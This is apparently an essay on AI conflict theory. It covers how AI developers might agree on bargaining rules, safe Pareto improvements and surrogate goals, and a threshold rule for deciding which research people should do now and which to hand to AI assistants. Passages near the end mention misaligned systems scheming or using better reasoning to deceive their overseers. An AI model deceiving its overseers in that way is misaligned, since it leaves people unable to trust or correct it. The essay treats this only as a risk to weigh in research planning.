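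Torges adds that people tend to fear losses and to value very large gains less than proportionally, which should make them more eager to avoid a catastrophe than to win a bigger share. Human developers also share an evolutionary history and much of their culture. He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who don't know the full range of possible deals have a reason to explore it together, while those who do know it turn at once to tactics for getting the deal they prefer.

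Developers could use this opportunity to agree on similar rewards and training environments, or on common instructions for high-stakes negotiations, though Torges doubts that they could directly set what a neural network believes or which bargaining rule it follows. They could also build one system together, leaving no other system for it to bargain with. Clifton suggests, more modestly, that they agree only on the procedure their systems will use in the most dangerous disputes.

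### Doubts about the developers' advantage

Very capable agents might not need this help, because they could settle on a rule by argument. Torges allows that many advanced systems may try to work out the correct principles for dividing a gain, or at least principles that both sides can accept. He is unsure whether training will favour systems that reason this way. They would also have to argue honestly while knowing how much they stood to gain from each conclusion. In the earlier dispute over computing power, A got 66.7 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 50 under the Nash solution, so the extra 16.7 units would give A a motive to find the principles behind the first more convincing.

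Developers who don't know whom a rule favours may also not know whether it is any good. Suppose they choose a crude rule that wastes 30 of 100 units and gives each side 35. If they instead wait for AI systems to find an efficient rule, each side gets 50 on average if the systems agree on it and nothing if they don't. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of failure is below 30%. Torges recognises that early agreements may be very wasteful, and that on some ethical views the loss could be too large to accept for the sake of safety. A hasty rule could also be dangerous. For example, developers who all adopted the Fair Policy without settling what "fair" meant might wrongly think they had solved the problem.

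Rivalry between developers may be the most serious difficulty. In Torges's simple model, developers are playing a version of the concert game. If one is clearly ahead, it can choose first, and the other does best to follow. In a close race, each may lock in its choices before it sees the other's. If they release one system after another, each has a reason to hold out for the arrangement it prefers, hoping the other will adapt next time. Torges therefore considers coordination close to guaranteed only when one developer has a clear lead, and that developer may then become powerful enough that bargaining matters less. National projects may be especially unwilling to cooperate, and competition law could restrict what companies can agree on.

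A developer that already has far more computing power than its rivals, and expects this to continue, also knows that rule A will probably favour it. But overconfidence can help two developers agree. If each is 80% sure that it will have more computing power, both value rule A at 56 and rule B at 44, so they choose rule A immediately. One of them must be wrong and will later regret the agreement. Torges expects such agreements to be largely self-enforcing, because if Bob switches to rule B while Alice keeps to rule A, they both demand 60 and get nothing. Bob could still gain by switching if he convinced Alice that he could not switch back.

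Developers could also end up with compatible systems without discussing bargaining. Early systems might clash in minor ways, and engineers at each company might adjust them until they worked well together. Or many companies might buy the same bargaining software from one supplier. Torges thinks these routes are possible but less likely to work than a deliberate agreement, and trial and error requires AI progress to be slow enough for lessons from early systems to apply to later ones.

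### What waiting could lose

If Torges is right about developers, delay does harm that better theory can't undo. A superintelligence could calculate the effects of every bargaining rule far more accurately than anyone can today, but it would then also know which rule to hold out for. Once Alice and Bob both know that rule A is worth 60 to her and 40 to him, better theory will not make them indifferent between the rules again.

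Updateless agents might partly recover the advantage, because Alice and Bob could both follow the policy they would have chosen before they knew who would have more computing power. But this helps only if, at that earlier time, they would have thought each of them about equally likely to have more. Each must also be confident that the other is reasoning from the same starting point, and Alice has a reason to choose a later starting point because she would lose 10 units by accepting an even lottery between the rules.

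The chance to agree on a rule before anyone knows whom it would favour is lost mainly if the theory is left to the superhuman systems themselves. AI research assistants could still work out which rules are safe while developers remained unsure whom each rule would favour, and the developers could then agree on one. They would need to agree before learning whose system will be stronger, which may happen well before any system makes a dangerous commitment. Research that forecasts which company would gain from each rule could therefore do harm, because it gives developers something to fight over. Research showing that two rules lead to disaster when they meet gives every developer a reason to coordinate.

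## Which questions to work on now and which to hand over

Some parts of conflict theory are much safer to leave to AI systems than others, so it makes more sense to sort the questions one by one than to accept or reject deferral for the whole field. It helps to ask of each:

- Will somebody have to make a decision that depends on the answer before handover?
- Can AI systems answer it in a way that people can check?
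- Would groundwork by people help AI systems answer it sooner or better?

A decision can be needed early because a conflict is near, or because a company is about to train a habit into an AI system or write a rule that would prevent the use of a later method. An answer is hard to check if neither proof nor experiment can settle the question, or if an AI system's own decision theory might bias the answer. If AI systems would fight even with the right theory, an answer is useful only if it changes what developers do.

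People should probably work now on whether safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) require foreknowledge independence, the stricter of the two conditions on agents' demands. Researchers don't yet know the answer, and developers may settle how their systems make demands before any AI system can answer the question reliably. A proof checker can't decide it either. A shorter proof of a known theorem about SPIs can wait, because no decision depends on it and a computer can check it.

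People can also leave a question alone because the answer would not help much. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says he is not especially excited about searching for new symmetrical bargaining rules that agents might more naturally converge on. He would rather work on the incentives that lead agents to refuse any symmetrical bargain.

Many questions do not need an answer this year, but AI systems would probably answer them badly if given only the question. The sensible course is to prepare these questions by defining terms, collecting examples and deciding what a good answer would look like.

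### A threshold for starting now

A simple rule combines these considerations. Work on a question now if

*qv* + (1 − *q*)*r* > *c*.

Here *q* is the chance that somebody must make a decision that depends on the answer before AI systems can give an answer people can trust. The work is worth *v* if that happens, and otherwise *r*, as a head start for later research. Finally, *c* is the value of everything given up to do the work, including whatever else the researchers could have done with their time.

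Suppose that *v* is 60, *r* is 2 and *c* is 10. If *q* is 10%, the work is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, which is less than *c*. If *q* is 20%, it is worth 13.6. Its worth equals *c* when *q* is (*c* − *r*)/(*v* − *r*), or 8/58, which is about 14%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them for a real question, so they are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

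| Change to the example | *v* | *r* | *c* | Work now if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 2 | 10 | 14% |
| An early answer is worth half as much | 30 | 2 | 10 | 29% |
| An early answer is worth twice as much | 120 | 2 | 10 | 7% |
| A head start is worth nothing | 60 | 0 | 10 | 17% |
| A head start is worth three times as much | 60 | 6 | 10 | 7% |
| The researchers have better things to do | 60 | 2 | 25 | 40% |

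If a head start is worth more than the effort it takes, people should do the work now, even if no early decision will depend on it. A head start is unlikely to justify the effort for a theorem that an AI system could prove in an afternoon, but is more likely to for work that teaches people to recognise a good answer.

*v* is easy to overestimate. An early answer is worth the full 60 only if researchers find it and a developer acts on it. If each has a 50% chance of happening, *v* falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 62%. If the researchers' chance drops to 10%, *v* falls to 3, and no value of *q* would justify a cost of 10. Commitment races may be such a question, since they matter a great deal but specialists have struggled with them for years. A narrower question may be a better use of time, such as DiGiovanni's question of which decisions about early systems' commitments are probably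 bad. People could answer that without a complete theory.

Researchers can reapply the rule every few months. The chance *q* falls if AI systems start to give reliable answers, and rises if a company announces that its system will soon negotiate on the company's behalf.

### How one agenda divides the work

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda for SPI research, written by DiGiovanni, is a compromise between doing the theory now and leaving it to AI systems. Under it, people will test how current models handle SPIs, study the questions most likely to affect early choices, and prepare other questions for AI research assistants.

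One question the agenda keeps for people is whether agents would still want to use SPIs if they did not choose their commitments independently. The 2024 proof assumes that they choose independently. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni and his colleagues found that the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but they want to check, because an agent that announces its commitment first may influence everyone else's. More speculatively, an advanced system might also respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind its counterpart's commitment. If SPIs are harder to agree on after one side has moved, a developer that waits for its rival could lose the chance to use one.

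Another question is what agents can verify about each other. B may want proof that A is not demanding more because B has agreed to an SPI. This is hard to prove because it depends on what A would have done if B had refused. If A instead gives its successor a surrogate goal and lets the successor do all the bargaining, B may only need to verify the change of goal. Surrogate goals arguably have to come before other bargaining commitments, so developers would need to know about this early.

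The agenda also includes working out which bargaining decisions developers should leave to successors that already have surrogate goals, and collecting scenarios in which early choices rule SPIs out. DiGiovanni hopes to turn the scenarios into a short checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems. He may drop the checklist if most of the danger turns out to have causes it can't address, but the scenarios could still help researchers design tests or choose training material.

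The results will go into an explanation for technical staff at AI companies who make decisions about training and deployment but may not know this branch of game theory. They will be asked only for low-effort measures that keep SPIs possible. DiGiovanni expects this to be less controversial than asking companies to make SPIs a priority. Limiting the request in this way also makes the work easier to justify, because a company may adopt a low-effort measure even if it thinks it will probably never need it.

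Testing current models is work for people to do now, because a company needs to know about a model's mistakes while it is still using or training that model. The planned tests check whether models recommend irreversible commitments incompatible with SPIs, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. They also check for reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding the definition of an SPI or being confident about a point on which specialists disagree. A model might also make a high-stakes commitment without looking for relevant information, even though it has the time and tools to do so.

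The first tests will be conversations, followed by negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then more elaborate simulations. The researchers also want to see whether giving a model reading material about SPIs is enough to correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni admits that clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If the researchers learn little from the tests, they will put more effort into the conceptual questions and into preparing for automation.

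Some engineering can also begin before anyone has settled the theory. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make an agent built on a language model respond to threats against a surrogate goal as it responds to threats against its original goal. Changing how the agent responds to the original threats instead might leave it worse off if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. According to the paper, developers can use a surrogate goal without first working out how strong their bargaining position is. A developer could therefore start building one while researchers are still studying which demands are safe.

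### What the agenda leaves to AI systems

One question DiGiovanni plans to delegate is how attitudes to decision theory affect the use of SPIs. He considers this less urgent than the questions above, but the Kimi experiment suggests that training can change these attitudes by accident, so developers may already be making decisions that depend on the answer.

Even so, people may not be able to answer the question in time to help. If *q* is 40% and the question's difficulty lowers *v* to 15, work now is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2, still less than a cost of 10. In that case it is better to prepare the question for AI assistants and warn developers that their training may be influencing the result.

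To prepare for handover, the Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark for SPI research. It should help the researchers decide which tasks AI systems can do from start to finish. For the rest, they want to know when a system should stop and consult a person, and how to divide the work into parts that it can do. DiGiovanni's examples of tasks include:

- finding places where a complicated document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs";
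- telling important objections from ones that are irrelevant or only superficially plausible;
- reproducing unpublished results, including finding and fixing errors in claims about SPIs;
- stating and proving results in formal models;
- helping to judge other models' or people's work on these tasks.

Unpublished results are good for testing a model because it is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But keeping them unpublished leaves AI systems with less to learn from. The researchers could hold back a few results for testing and publish the rest.

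They also plan to collect annotated examples of useful exchanges with AI systems, task descriptions that worked well, and arguments that look compelling but have subtle flaws. The flawed arguments could be especially valuable as practice for reviewers. DiGiovanni wants software that records examples while researchers do their ordinary work, so that collecting them takes little extra work. He would also concentrate on tasks that AI systems may do better than people, such as checking a large body of arguments for consistency.

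Researchers will also write questions narrow enough to delegate. "Are SPIs safe?" is too vague. A better question is whether, in the model used for the 2024 proof, B still prefers to take part if A announces its commitment first. Researchers could then check that an answer keeps to the stated assumptions. The agenda also calls for clearer quality standards, including a decision about which aspects of a result an AI system can, with little effort, check or summarise for a human reviewer.

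Better models could make some of this preparation worthless. DiGiovanni cites the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods built around human expertise. Instructions that compensate for a quirk of today's models may be useless within a year. A collection of subtle errors in arguments about SPIs should stay useful for longer, because people will still need to check whether later models make the same errors.

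### Why people might do work that AI systems could repeat

Some answers are useful mainly to people. Suppose two companies want to let obedient AI systems negotiate over a shared supply of computing power. If the companies learn beforehand that the systems have a one-in-ten chance of making incompatible commitments, they might wait or leave the decision to people. If an AI system works out this probability a month after deployment, the companies will already have taken the risk, even if the system's reasoning is perfect.

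Developers also need advice before they train their systems. In the discussion under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni suggests that, as a modest alternative to settling decision theory, developers could instruct intent-aligned systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems when they think they must act without consulting people. He cites the "law of earlier failure", the idea that projects often fail at a simpler step than the one experts worry about, as a reason to give advice that may sound obvious. People must also know enough about decision theory to recognise which problems deserve caution.

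DiGiovanni cites Paul Christiano, who gave similar reasons for doing alignment research that AI systems may later repeat. Christiano was commenting on Jan Leike's proposal to build AI systems that help align their successors. He largely favoured the proposal, and called the prospect of such help a major reason his own work might not matter in the long term. But he saw several ways relying on it could fail.

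Several reasons for not leaving alignment research to future AI systems also apply to conflict theory. AI systems might become dangerous before they can solve alignment, or might remain worse than people at some parts of the research. People might struggle to oversee the work because they could not tell what counts as progress. Parts of the work might also depend on one another, so extra labour later could not make up for a late start.

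Christiano also thought that alignment might be insoluble. If people discovered this early, they could respond better, for instance by avoiding dangerous forms of AI. The same reasoning makes negative results in conflict theory more valuable than they might seem. Suppose researchers showed that no known bargaining method protects rivals that can't verify each other's commitments. That could persuade the rivals' developers to build one system together or to keep their systems from making binding commitments, even though it wouldn't help the rivals bargain.

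Christiano concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. He thought the best argument for direct research was that people who work hard on a problem learn how to automate it, but that in that case they should spend a significant fraction of their time on automation. For conflict theory, this favours researchers who both prove a few results and study where AI assistants go wrong over those who do only one.

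A commenter in the same discussion suggested that learning to judge answers could take most of the effort. The commenter guessed that people had spent perhaps ten times as much effort learning what makes a good encryption method, including which attacks it must withstand, as they spent using that knowledge to design AES, a widely used method. Christiano maintained that recognising a good method, or a good attack, is still easier than inventing one. Both points could hold for SPIs. A reviewer might easily see why a scheme fails once somebody points out that it encourages larger demands, but somebody has to discover that danger first. AI systems may become good at finding such dangers themselves, which would reduce the value of human groundwork.

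### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

Even useful research may be worth less than other work the same people could do, such as alignment research, without which no AI research assistants would be safe to rely on. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats automating alignment research as an especially important use of AI labour. If this automation succeeds, people could use trustworthy assistants for conflict theory and many other problems.

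They could also try to improve AI systems' general conceptual reasoning. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Stastny consider this necessary for full deference. Systems that people defer to would also have to keep improving any important abilities that might otherwise fall behind. Companies have weak incentives to develop conceptual reasoning, because customers can't easily compare systems on research whose quality may take years to judge, so a modest effort outside the companies might make a noticeable difference.

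Suppose a year of work on SPIs would add 10 units of value to conflict theory, while a year of work on general reasoning would add one unit to each of 20 fields. The general work would be twice as valuable, even though conflict theory would gain much less from it. It might also let companies rely on safer AI systems. A company that could get the reasoning it needs from a less capable system would have less reason to train a more capable one, which would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

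But the same abilities could help a misaligned system work out how to deceive its overseers, or help a reckless company make better decisions about its own AI research. And if companies continue to check all conceptual work closely, they will be able to use only as much as human reviewers can check, so better reasoning would bring fewer benefits without removing these dangers. Because of this concern about dual use, DiGiovanni plans by default to use the SPI benchmark internally and not give it to AI companies as a training target.

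Keeping a benchmark private prevents companies from using it to improve their systems. People would want to share it if they worried more about poor conceptual reasoning than about scheming or a race between companies. There is less reason to withhold material that explains SPIs, since it mostly teaches models about one subject and should improve their general reasoning less. The agenda proposes that companies include good material of this kind in their training data.

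Interventions meant to prevent conflict can also backfire. Rivals may exploit a system whose developer has made it more conciliatory, while making it tougher may lead it into more conflicts. DiGiovanni favours SPIs partly because the main kinds don't themselves change what each agent demands. But attempts to prevent lock-out could have harmful side effects, so he limits the planned tests to clear mistakes about SPIs and avoids trying to change how models bargain in general.

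The threshold rule can account for that risk. Suppose early advice has a one-in-five chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. Then *v* falls from 60 to 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 60 = 36, and the threshold rises from 14% to 24%. More research before giving the advice might reduce the risk but could also make the advice arrive too late.

People also differ in how much they would give up to work on conflict theory. Someone who could do excellent alignment research might give up work worth 25 units, so she should choose conflict theory only for questions on which *q* is above 40%. For a game theorist whose next best project is worth 5 units, a *q* of about 5% is enough. The first few specialists can also choose the most urgent questions, leaving later recruits with ones that matter less or that AI systems are more likely to answer in time. It could therefore be worth having a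 dozen people work on the theory now even if it isn't worth having a hundred.
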